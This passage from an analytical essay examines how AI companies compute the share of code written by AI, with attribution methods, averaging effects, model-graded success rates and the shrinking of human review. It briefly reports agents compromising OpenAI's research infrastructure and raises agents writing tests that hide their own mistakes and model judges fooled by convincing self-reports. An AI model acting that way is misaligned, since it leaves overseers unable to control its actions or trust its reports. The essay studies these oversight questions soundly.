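The middle column measures adoption. In the main comparison, Johnston and colleagues took everyone who had used either product in the past 28 days and checked whether they had used Codex at least once. A lawyer who had Codex summarize a contract counts the same as an engineer who runs it all day. Like Altman's remark about Codex users, this measure provides little evidence about who wrote the code.

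The 99.8% is Codex's share of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated with Codex or ChatGPT. It is easier to mistake for a share of code, but the total excludes lines that people typed. If engineers had typed half of the company's merged code by hand, the figure could still have been 99.8%.

Much of what Codex generates is plans, commands, explanations and documents rather than code, and it often abandons code that doesn't work. In one week in June, about 40% of turns across all Codex users (a turn is a user's request and the agent's response) involved no external tool, and few of those turns can have changed any files. The Sora team used about 5 billion tokens in four weeks. At roughly ten tokens a line, that would be enough for 500 million lines of code, far more than any phone app contains, so nearly all of those tokens must have gone on reading, planning and attempts that the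 team didn't keep.

A token share also depends a lot on how it is averaged. Among engineers with accounts through outside organizations, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens. The second number is higher because engineers who adopt Codex generate much more text than those who don't. The gap is smaller at OpenAI, where Codex accounts for 99.8% of the company's tokens. For the average worker there, OpenAI says only that the share is more than 85%.

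Growth in token output is also a poor measure of growth in code. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI engineer's token output across the two products rose 27-fold. The median in customer support rose 32-fold, though support staff probably didn't increase their code production more than engineers did.

The study is more informative about how people at OpenAI work. Johnston and colleagues counted how many agents each person ran at once during one week in June. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at some point. Only 10.7% never had more than one, compared with about two-thirds of outside users. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total, while the heaviest 1% of users ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents in parallel.

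The study makes a high AI share of code at OpenAI more plausible, because people who supervise five agents at once presumably don't type much code. But it doesn't measure that share. It is also a poor guide to other companies, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge, because OpenAI's employees know the models well and have no limits on their use, and the company ran training sessions to get every department using Codex.

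### Google's 75%

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*. Shopifreaks reports that the code then goes through review.

Pichai's 75% figure covers code across all of Google, not AI research in particular. It leaves a quarter of the code to people or other sources, so he wasn't claiming that AI wrote nearly all of it. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is one part of a company that also runs a search engine and an advertising system, and the share of code written by AI there could be well above or below 75%.

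### Measurements, estimates and anecdotes

Most of these statements are too different in kind to rank by percentage.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Almost all new code" comes from "Codex users" | OpenAI's new code | A fact about who uses the tool |
| December 2025 | Hum and Marsan, OpenAI | 85% | The Sora app for Android | Estimate |
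| January 2026 | "Roon", OpenAI | 100% | His own code | Anecdote |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | "Instrumental in creating itself" | Work on GPT-5.3-Codex | Examples, with no percentage |
| February 2026 | Lopopolo, OpenAI | No hand-written lines | One internal product | A rule the team set itself |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Google | 75% | New code across Google | Company figure |
| April 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "Hard to know what percent is not" | OpenAI's code | Impression |
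| April 2026 | Brockman | 20% to 80% during December | "Your code" | Impression |
| June 2026 | Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI | 99.8% | Text from Codex and ChatGPT | Measurement, but not of code |

OpenAI has measured its token use to a tenth of a percentage point, but for its code it has offered only an estimate for one app and individuals' remarks. Google has given a single company-wide figure. Anthropic has published a measurement of its merged code, in addition to estimates and anecdotes like OpenAI's.

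OpenAI hasn't published the share of its merged lines that AI writes, but that doesn't mean the share is lower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can count tokens by department, so it could probably work out the share. There are ordinary reasons it might not have published one, including the difficulty of separating people's work from the models'. By June 2026 the average OpenAI engineer was generating 99% of their output tokens with Codex, and some teams had stopped typing code. A share as high as Anthropic's wouldn't be surprising, but a share of 60% would also be consistent with nearly everything OpenAI has said.

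## How the percentages are computed

If OpenAI decided to publish its own share of merged code, the arithmetic would be a single division:

AI share of code = lines credited to a model ÷ all lines counted

To calculate the percentage of its code written by AI, a company has to choose which files to count, how to tell lines written by a model from lines written by a person, what period to cover, and whether an engineer who merges 10,000 lines should count more than one who merges 100. Executives rarely explain these choices when they quote a percentage, but companies that sell coding tools do, because their customers want to calculate the same percentage for their own code.

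### Which lines go into the total

JetBrains' dashboard manual, *AI activity and impact*, defines the rate as committed AI-generated lines divided by the sum of committed AI-generated and human-authored lines. Cursor, whose code editor includes an agent, divides by all lines changed in commits, according to its *Usage Analytics*. It puts any line it can't trace to its own tools under "Other". That could be a line someone typed, a line from another company's agent, or part of a file that an ordinary program produced.

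Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that AI was completing half of the characters in the company's code. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed. This left out pasted characters, a large category. If an engineer accepts 1,000 characters, types 1,000 and pastes 2,000, the AI share is 50% by this method, but only 25% of what entered the file.

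The headline of TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives the share for 2024 as 25%, compared with the 50% reported for the same year. Pasting may not fully explain the difference, since code in an editor can also change a good deal before it reaches a repository. Comparing the 50% from 2024 with the 75% from 2026 would probably mix two different measures and underestimate the growth.

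When Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, judged Amodei's forecast, he left out code that models write during training. This rule is hard to apply to the practice environments where models learn to program, each of which has a task and an automatic way of grading it. Greenblatt would count an AI's work on these environments if Anthropic's employees might plausibly have done it themselves. He probably wouldn't count environments that a model produces in bulk, which he considers closer to synthetic data. He could therefore count one file and leave out another that is very similar.

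For ordinary product code, the percentage also depends on which lines are counted. One programmer who commented on the Redwood Research post had often seen comments, defensive error handling and tests take up five times as many lines as the "real" code. If a person writes a 100-line feature and an agent adds 500 lines of this kind, the AI share is 83% when the company counts every line and zero when it counts only the feature. The programmer thought the extra lines usually had some value, so leaving them out would be wrong too. But another commenter had seen what looked like AI-written code in which three-quarters of the endpoints (the addresses where a program accepts requests) were unused.

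Models may also use more lines than people to do the same thing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, reports that ten of them added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. If that ratio held for a model that wrote 80 of every 100 lines, those 80 lines would do the work of about 44 human-written ones. Counted with the other 20 lines, the model's share would be 69% instead of 80%. Current models could be more or less wordy than those in the trial, so the size of this correction is very uncertain.

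### How a company tells whose line it is

The most exact method compares what an agent wrote with what someone later merged. Anthropic does this for customers of Claude Code and publishes the procedure. After a merge, its software works through four steps:

1. It extracts the lines that the pull request added.
2. It finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to two days after.
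3. It evens out spacing, capital letters and quotation marks, then looks for each added line in what Claude wrote during those sessions.
4. It counts the matching lines and the total.

The software skips blank lines, lines of three characters or fewer, and lines containing only brackets, because they would often match by accident. It also skips files it recognises as machine-generated. Anthropic calls the results an underestimate because it counts only lines where it is highly confident that Claude Code was involved.

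Cursor stores a fingerprint of each line its AI suggests and later compares these fingerprints with the lines in the same author's commits. Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* defines non-AI lines as all lines minus AI lines, so any AI line the software misses counts as non-AI.

A sample commit in the same documentation has 120 added lines, 90 of them from AI, and 30 deleted lines, 15 of them from AI. The AI share is 75% of the additions, 50% of the deletions and 70% of the two combined. Anthropic's procedure would count only the additions.

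Some dashboards also report the lines that users "accepted", a measure left over from autocomplete. An agent edits files without waiting for anyone to accept each suggestion, so GitHub leaves these edits out of its count of suggested lines and records them separately. JetBrains treats everything an agent such as Codex writes as accepted unless the user rolls it back. A line can therefore count as accepted even if nobody looked at it or it was removed before the commit.

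People outside a company can't see its session logs, so they look for signs of agent use in public repositories. Many agents sign their commits as co-authors, and these signatures are searchable. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for such traces in 128,018 GitHub projects in *Agentic Much?* (2026) and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents. The same researchers caution in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) that simple counts of these traces are imprecise and may include false positives.

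Labels also miss a lot of work. Amplifying (2026), which indexes agents' public output, had counted 136.1 million signed commits and similar items by 24 August 2026, and describes its counts as minimums. Claude Code accounted for 77% of them, partly because it leaves a public signature by default. Codex doesn't sign commits, so Amplifying could count only the pull requests from its cloud version. Work done inside an editor often appears under the developer's own name. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had built a large share of new projects almost entirely, even though a significant amount of agent activity went undetected.

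A label applies to a whole commit, so it doesn't show how many of the lines an agent wrote. If a person writes 280 lines, an agent writes 20 and the agent signs the commit, a simple count credits the agent with all 300. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone, so these errors could add up to many lines. A code-review tool called cubic reads more detailed notes attached to commits and sorts lines into "Human", "Mixed" and "AI". The "Mixed" category describes shared work more accurately, but a company that wants one percentage still has to decide how to count those lines.

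The remaining method is to ask people. Cherny's and roon's figures of 100% are self-reports, and most of the executives' round numbers are probably based on impressions too. Someone who no longer types any code can report that reliably. For everyone else, the answer depends on what they count as writing. One commenter on the Redwood Research post said that Claude wrote more than 90% of their lines, but mostly as "a more heavily automated keyboard" under close supervision. They thought it did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time, so they could have answered either 90% or 10% in good faith.

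### Where attribution goes wrong

Matching logs to merged code works well when an agent writes a file and nobody touches it afterwards. Other cases are harder.

Suppose Claude writes a line that lets a program retry a failed request 3 times, and an engineer changes the 3 to 30. Anthropic withdraws credit only when developers have changed the code by more than 20%, so the line would probably still count as Claude's, even though the engineer made the decision that matters. Cursor's method would probably count the line as "Other", since even an automatic formatter can break the match with what the model wrote. Neither result is clearly wrong, because the engineer and the model each did part of the work and a method with two categories has to assign the line to one of them.

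**A model rewrites a person's line.** Version-control software usually records a changed line as one deletion and one addition. If an agent renames a variable that appears in 300 lines of an engineer's code, the pull request adds 300 lines, all of which match what the agent wrote. The agent gets credit for them even though the engineer worked out nearly everything they do, so the AI share comes out too high. Moving a function from one file to another can have the same effect.

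A function copied from a chatbot doesn't appear in the agent's session log, so it counts as the person's, as does code written by a different agent. If Claude Code wrote half of a company's lines and Cursor wrote 30%, Cursor's dashboard would show 30% and put Claude's half under "Other". Google's old method ignored pasted text instead of attributing it to anyone, but this also excluded code that engineers had copied from their own earlier work.

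When an agent adds a library to a project, an ordinary program may rewrite thousands of lines in the file that records library versions. A percentage based on commit labels counts all those lines as the agent's. Anthropic's procedure for customers excludes the file from both the numerator and the denominator.

Delays in merging cause a simpler error. If Claude writes a feature and the team merges it five weeks later, the session falls outside Anthropic's 21-day window, so the code isn't counted as Claude's even if nobody changed it. This probably affects large, slow projects more than small repairs.

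### Anthropic's footnote

The third footnote of *When AI builds itself* is the fullest explanation Anthropic has given of its measured share. Anthropic attributes the gap between the leaders' 90% and its own measurement to one-off code, lines that its attribution system missed, and machine-generated files. It doesn't say how large any of these is, but the example of a hypothetical company can show how much they might matter.

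Suppose the company merges 1,000,000 lines in a month. Its attribution system credits 800,000 to the model. Of the other 200,000, ordinary programs generated 60,000, the model wrote 40,000 that the system missed, and people typed 100,000.

| Calculation | Model's lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 80% |
| Leaving out machine-generated lines | 800,000 | 940,000 | 85% |
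| Also restoring the model's missed lines | 840,000 | 940,000 | 89% |
| Also adding 1,000,000 one-off lines, 98% of them the model's | 1,820,000 | 1,940,000 | 94% |

All the rows describe the same work at the same company, so an executive who says 90% and an analyst who reports 80% could both be right about the same month. The measured share makes people's part look twice as large as it is, because they typed only half of the lines that the system didn't credit to the model.

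The two corrections in the example also reduce how much one-off code the leaders' estimate requires. If people had typed all 200,000 lines, with none machine-generated or missed, the company would need 1,250,000 one-off lines to raise the share from 80% to 90%. With the corrections, it would need only about 75,000. The leaders' 90% could therefore be right even if Anthropic's researchers wrote fairly few one-off scripts.

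Anthropic calls its measure conservative, meaning that on balance its errors lower the model's share, but it gives only the reasons the share might be too low. The footnote leaves out errors that raise the share, such as counting a person's line as the model's after the model renames a variable in it or lightly edits it. If 50,000 of the 800,000 credited lines were people's code that the model had renamed or moved, the 89% in the third row would fall to 84%. Anthropic may have checked for this, and the model's uncredited lines may well outnumber the wrongly credited ones.

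The footnote also suggests that Anthropic measures itself slightly differently from how it measures its customers. Anthropic's own total includes machine-generated files, which the customer procedure drops. Either the internal rules are different or the filter catches only some of these files. A customer whose dashboard shows 80% may therefore have a lower AI share than Anthropic had when its own figure was 80%.

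### What period the figure covers

Anthropic's figure is the AI-written share of newly merged code, not of all the code the company has. If a company with 5,000,000 old hand-written lines merges another 1,000,000, and its model wrote 800,000 of those, the AI share is 80% of the new code but 13% of the whole codebase. The present-tense claim "Claude writes 80% of our code" is therefore a fair summary of what Anthropic measured, but the past-tense "Claude wrote 80% of our code" is not.

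The length of the period matters most when both the share and the volume are growing quickly. Suppose a company merges 1,000,000 lines in April, 2,000,000 in May and 3,000,000 in June, with AI shares of 70%, 80% and 90%. The share for the quarter is 83% rather than 80% because June has the most lines. At the end of June, the company could accurately report 90% for the month or 83% for the quarter.

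Very short periods can also mislead, because code isn't always committed on the day someone works on it. METR (2026) compared the lines that one staff member committed each day in January with estimates of how long that day's tasks would have taken. The line counts explained about 46% of the variation in those estimates. Some code was never committed, and some was committed on a later day. One large merge could easily dominate a daily share, so a month is a more sensible minimum.

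The figure for a finished period can also change afterwards. In *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a post on Cursor's user forum, a customer noticed that the share for October 2025 was about 40%, but remembered seeing 18% for the same month when they looked the year before. According to the reply, Cursor had refined the calculation over time, and filters and code formatters could also affect the number. The 18% is only the customer's recollection, but if a revision can double the share for a past month, a rising line on a chart is good evidence of growth only if the company has recalculated the earlier months by the same method.

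### How people and teams are averaged

A company-wide share of lines weights each team by the number of lines it merges. If AI writes 90% of the code on teams that merge 30% of a company's lines, and 33% on the other teams, the company's share is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 33%, or about 50%, though no team is close to that. If the company has ten teams and two are at 90%, the unweighted average across teams is 44% and the median team is at 33%.

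This weighting may not have mattered much for a statement Anthropic made in January 2026. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that "across teams, 70–90% of code" was being written with Claude Code's assistance. If the lowest team was at 70% and the highest at 90%, the company's share was between the two, whatever the teams' sizes. The figure could also have been a rough range for the whole company. "Assistance" has a more specific meaning here than in ordinary use, since Anthropic's dashboard counts a line as assisted if it matches Claude's output. However, it counts a whole pull request as assisted if just one line matches.

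Differences between individual engineers are much larger. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week with the tool. At the 90th percentile the number is closer to 9,000, and the top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000. Not all of these lines end up in merged code.

One heavy user of agents can raise a company's AI share well above what most of its engineers would report about themselves. Suppose ten engineers each type 300 lines a week. Nine of them also merge 700 lines from an agent, so each has an AI share of 70%. The tenth merges 9,000 lines from agents and has a share of 97%. The median of the ten shares is 70% and the mean is 73%, but the company's share is 84% because agents wrote 15,300 of the 18,300 merged lines.

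The size of this effect has an exact formula:

line-weighted share = average of the individual shares + (covariance of lines merged and AI share ÷ average lines merged)

The covariance is positive when people who merge more lines also have AI write a larger share of their code. In the example, the second term adds 11 percentage points to the average of 73%. That term would be zero, and the two averages would be equal, if everyone merged the same number of lines or if people who merged many lines used AI as much as those who merged few.

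The covariance is almost certainly positive, because running more agents produces both more lines and a higher AI share. DX, which measures developers' productivity, found that daily AI users merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week, compared with 1.5 for people who didn't use AI. The daily users may have been more productive already, but the reason for the gap doesn't affect the average. The gap in pull requests is much smaller than the gap in lines between Cursor's heavy and median users, so weighting by pull requests would probably raise the share less than weighting by lines.

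A company can avoid the problem by counting engineers instead of lines. Meta set a goal for the first half of 2026 for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI, according to Claw Times, which credits Business Insider. Heavy users can't distort this measure, because an engineer who merges 40,000 lines counts once. But it gives only a rough idea of how much of the company's code AI writes. If all of Meta's engineers merged the same number of lines and exactly 65% of them passed the 75% mark, the AI share of lines could be anywhere from 49% to 91%, depending on how much AI code each group merged.

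The same distinction applies to the amount of code per person. Anthropic wrote that "the typical engineer" was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa points out that this figure is the total code divided by the number of contributors, so it may not hold for the median contributor. Anthropic also counts anyone who has authored a change in the past twelve months as an active contributor. A salesperson who made one small fix would therefore lower the average, and someone running several hundred agents could raise it a great deal.

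A company-wide average can also hide which code people still write. A commenter on the Redwood Research post imagined a company where AI writes all of nine straightforward web apps, while people write most of a tenth codebase containing the company's most valuable algorithms. If the ten codebases are similar in size, AI has written about 90% of the lines but very little of the most valuable code. Another commenter said an Anthropic employee had told them that 90% wasn't a crazy figure, but that "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%".

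## What people still do to code that models write

The share of lines a model writes doesn't measure an engineer's work in choosing what to build, correcting an agent halfway through or rejecting its work. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, in about two hours. Claude presumably wrote all the code this took, but the engineer decided to give it the problem and let it work on live systems.

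People at AI developers leave most of the work of writing code, and much of the work of checking it, to models. They have kept a larger share of the decisions about what to build and release, though a smaller share than in 2025.

### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its best models. It also used software to analyse 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August.

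The respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of it. Some may have counted a task as fully delegated even if it needed a quick check, and others only if it needed none. Under either reading, people still had to supervise much of the work they used Claude for.

People were most willing to delegate work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of the codebase, or dull. On average, they said 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. They also gave Claude simple problems in areas they didn't know well. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything likely to take under ten minutes. Another did some tasks by hand because Claude lacked the engineer's background knowledge of the team's code, and writing it all into a prompt would have taken too long.

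They kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem, so the task still needed an expert even when it was delegated.

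The transcripts show how quickly the division of work was changing:

| In Claude Code transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Average complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share that involved building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share that involved design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

People were giving Claude harder tasks and intervening less. Design and planning grew tenfold as a share of use, although staff said they kept these tasks for themselves. Many described the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept as a "moving target".

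The survey probably overrepresents enthusiasts. About half the respondents answered a post on Slack, the company's chat system, and the rest replied to direct messages that most recipients ignored. The answers also weren't anonymous, so employees had some reason to praise the company's product. Both biases would tend to raise the amount people said they could delegate, so the true figure for 2025 may have been even lower. But the 2025 figure is a poor guide to late 2026, because the models have improved so much since.

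### Specifying the task and steering the agent

By June 2026, Anthropic's view was that its engineers had to give Claude a goal but no longer a method. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes an example from August, a sprint that began because users found the site slow. The team focused on four common sequences of actions that make up 95% of user activity, and ran the project from one Slack channel with Claude in every thread. Claude built the benchmarks. The time before a user could type on a freshly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 at the 75th percentile, meaning three-quarters of page loads were at least that fast.

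The engineers call their approach hill climbing, which generally means making a change, measuring the result and keeping the change if the number improves. It works well for speed because timing the code shows whether a change helped. People have to give more direction when there is no such measurement, for example when they want a new feature that customers will like.

In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a 2025 talk about building Claude Code, Wolff argued that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to making architectural decisions, such as how to divide a program into parts. He also recommended "rapid unshipping", or quickly withdrawing features that don't work out. When code takes so little effort to produce, a team can ask an agent for a working version, try it, and then revise what it asked for.

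OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that the company's researchers' agents generated in 2026. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because an important decision can be very short. An agent might save a week of computing by advising against an experiment in twenty words, but need many thousands to write the experiment's code. OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is better evidence.

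People also still correct agents mid-task. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one intervention. By June 2026, the rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year, including on the hardest tasks.

### When a model grades the work

On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude classifies each session as a success only if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections.

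The rule is strict about corrections, since a session counts against Claude if the engineer had to correct one mistake, even if the result was then excellent. It may be lenient in other ways, because a judge that has only the session can't detect a bug that appears a week after the code is merged. It could also mistake an engineer's silence for satisfaction when the engineer has given up and fixed the code by hand.

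How much could a lenient judge have inflated the 76%? Suppose the judge always passes good sessions but also passes some fixed share of bad ones. That share can't be above 26%, or the earlier success rate would have been higher than 26% even if Claude had failed every task. At exactly 26%, the true success rate in May would have been:

(76% − 26%) ÷ (100% − 26%) ≈ 68%

On these assumptions, the true rate was between 68% and 76%. If the leniency was constant, it can't explain the improvement either, and would have made the improvement look smaller than it was.

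The calculation no longer holds if the judge has become more lenient over time. This could happen even if Anthropic never changed the judge, because newer models may make subtler mistakes and describe their work more convincingly. The judge and the agent are both versions of Claude, so they could also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Engineers learn which problems are worth giving to Claude, which could raise the success rate without any change in the model. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term.

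The company tested a Claude judge for bias in a different experiment, which compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with what people had done. In 127 cases where the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so Claude judges don't always favor models. Having both Claude and the engineers involved grade a sample of coding sessions would test the 76% figure more directly.

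### Whether the code is as good as a person's

Code can do what the user asked and still be bad if other engineers will struggle to understand it or build on it. Anthropic relies on its employees' opinions to judge this. Many of them believe that Claude's code was worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. Anthropic says its staff don't all agree, although it states the trend as fact in a highlighted passage of the same article. The company expected Claude's code to be better than human-written code within the year.

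The claim "roughly at parity" is also hard to check once Claude writes most of the code, because there are fewer new human-written changes to compare with Claude's. Those that remain may be unusual, since people probably keep some of the hardest work for themselves. A fair test would have engineers rate changes of similar difficulty without knowing who wrote them.

Outside Anthropic, a forum thread started by mustaphah (2026), *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, discusses a METR note of the same name. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. The title means that many fixes that pass would still not be accepted into the project. One programmer in the thread had asked Codex for a fairly simple piece of code and got about 480 lines that worked but were hard to follow. When the programmer asked for a simpler version,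 Codex produced more than 600 lines, which were easier to follow but still seemed excessive to the programmer.

OpenAI's own results are uneven too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Engineers who work on those systems presumably reject or rewrite much more agent code than engineers who build web pages.

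### How review became the bottleneck

Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, argues that current AI is superhumanly fast but not superhumanly intelligent. This is awkward for reviewers, because code written quickly still needs checking and there is far more of it.

Code per engineer at Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes that year would have needed about eight hours a day to read their share at the same pace in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 45 in the third. People must therefore have been reading much faster or leaving a large part of the code unread.

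The claude.ai sprint had the same problem on a smaller scale. The team shipped 3,000 changes in two weeks. Reading them all at five minutes each would have taken 250 hours, enough to occupy more than three people full time for those two weeks. Wang and colleagues say guardrails made it safe to ship so many changes.

Anthropic has said that human review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. It treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) describes the changes as arriving faster than any human team could review them.

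Anthropic responded by having Claude review more of the code. The company tested its automated reviewer on past claude.ai incidents and found that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users.

A third is more impressive than it sounds, because all of these bugs had already got past the people and automatic checks in place at the time. The automated reviewer would have caught them in addition to whatever people caught. But there are several reasons not to treat the result as a measure of how safe the code is now:

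- Two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. If a company merges eight times as much code with the same number of serious bugs per line, and catches a third of them, it still ends up with more than five times as many as before.
- Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. If it had flagged nearly every change, catching a third of the bugs would be easy, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it.
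- The test counts a bug as caught if the reviewer would have found it. In practice, someone also has to believe the warning and fix the code.
- Anthropic says that its engineers wrote the faulty code. Claude may be worse at finding faults in code by another Claude, which could have made the same wrong assumption.

Other agents can reduce the last problem by reviewing a change without seeing the working history of the agent that wrote it, as they do on the Claude Code team. This helps when the first agent's reasoning has led it to a bad solution, but it doesn't help much when every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge.

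Human review may also be getting worse, for a reason Anthropic's employees raised in the 2025 interviews. Engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them if Claude does all the coding, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. One engineer sometimes worked without Claude on tasks it could have done, to stay sharp. Others weren't worried, and one thought the lost skills would come back if anyone ever needed them.

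### More code to test

Automated tests matter more when people read less of the code. Agents also add to the load on continuous integration, because each revision they submit can trigger another round of tests.

Anthropic uses test impact analysis to run only the tests that a code change could affect. The number of continuous-integration jobs there rose 25-fold in six months, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, and the company's engineers patched the test selection service three times before they found a sustainable solution.

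Growth of 25-fold in six months means doubling about every 39 days. At that rate, the service would have outgrown a patch that doubled its capacity in less than six weeks, so it isn't surprising that the first three patches didn't last. Selecting tests also involves a trade-off, because picking too many lengthens the queue and picking too few can let a bug reach the shared codebase even though a test for it exists.

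Other companies are under similar pressure. GitHub received roughly one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average.

Passing tests are also weaker evidence that code is correct when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. Suppose an engineer asks for a discount on orders "over $100" and means to include orders of exactly $100. An agent that takes the words literally will leave those orders out of the discount, and will probably write a test that leaves them out too. The test will then pass, and the mistake will remain until someone notices it.

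### Deciding to merge and answering for failures

Models now decide whether to merge some changes, but not all. The Claude Code team lets some changes through without human approval, and the OpenAI team that banned hand-written code allowed Codex to merge its own changes. Anthropic and OpenAI still leave the larger decisions to people, and OpenAI says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

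Responsibility for failures has shifted the least from people to models. According to Brockman, a human is still responsible for all code merged at OpenAI. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, one employee expected their future job to include "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". A person can read the changes one agent makes but, with a hundred agents, mostly has to trust the tests and the other agents. An Anthropic employee described days in 2026 when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

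Models do much of the repair work after a failure. In April 2026, with one engineer overseeing it, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. People still have to decide how much disruption a failure justifies. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI presents the pause as a commitment it kept, and coding agents can't make and keep such commitments.

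### Does it matter who typed the code?

Some engineers at Anthropic compare the change to earlier ones in programming. People once wrote instructions close to the machine's own, then moved to languages that leave the details to a compiler, a program that translates their code into machine code. Compilers have written practically all machine code for decades, and nobody concludes that programmers have stopped making software. On this view, when AI writes 90% of the code, people are still programming, but at a higher level and in English. These engineers think it matters little who writes the code as long as people choose the goals and check the results.

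The comparison between agents and compilers is good up to a point. A compiler follows fixed rules, and the programmer has already specified what the program should do. A request to "make the site faster" leaves nearly everything open, so the agent makes many choices that a programmer used to make. One of the engineers who made the comparison also pointed out that most programmers lost their deep understanding of computer memory when languages began to manage it for them. Losing their understanding of the code itself could be more serious, because agents make mistakes far more often than compilers do.

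The opposing view is that people are also directing and reviewing less, so their direction and review can't be relied on to make it unimportant who writes the code. Anthropic writes that the human role is narrowing at each step of AI development. Most of the evidence supports this, including the drop in corrections, the higher success rate on vague tasks and the use of an automated reviewer. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce human review further. If review is what slows a company down, each hour of it that the company can safely remove makes its agents more useful.

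Anthropic concedes that the judgment people still exercise may matter most, and that without it Claude would be a capable assistant. People can supervise well while doing less. If an engineer used to approve a hundred small fixes and now writes one good rule for approving them, she may have as much control as before. But an engineer who approves a hundred changes without reading them has given up most of that control, even though the company's records show a human approval for each one.

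The AI share of code would be the same in both cases. A more informative measure would be what share of merged changes a person had read, and how often that person asked for revisions. The Claude Code team's risk classifier already records part of this information when it sets how many people must approve a change.

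## From the share of code to the speed of work

If engineers still write as much code themselves as before, and AI writes a share *a* of the total, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is five at 80% and ten at 90%. For example, if an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and these are now a tenth of the total, the total is 1,000. Engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code might therefore seem to be working ten times as fast.

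Engineers may type much less code than they did before using AI. If an engineer who used to type 100 lines now types 10 and leaves the other 90 to an agent, the AI share is 90% but output hasn't changed. Even if output rose tenfold, the engineer would get ten times as much done only if writing code were the whole job and the new lines were as useful as the old ones. A 90% share is therefore compatible with a tenfold gain, no gain, or a loss if supervising the agent takes longer than typing would have.

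### Eight times as much code

The volume of code is a better starting point than the share. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in its engineers' productivity, because a line count measures the quantity of code but not its quality. It still takes the rise as a sign of acceleration. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write, so deliberate padding is unlikely, though a model can still write needlessly long programs.

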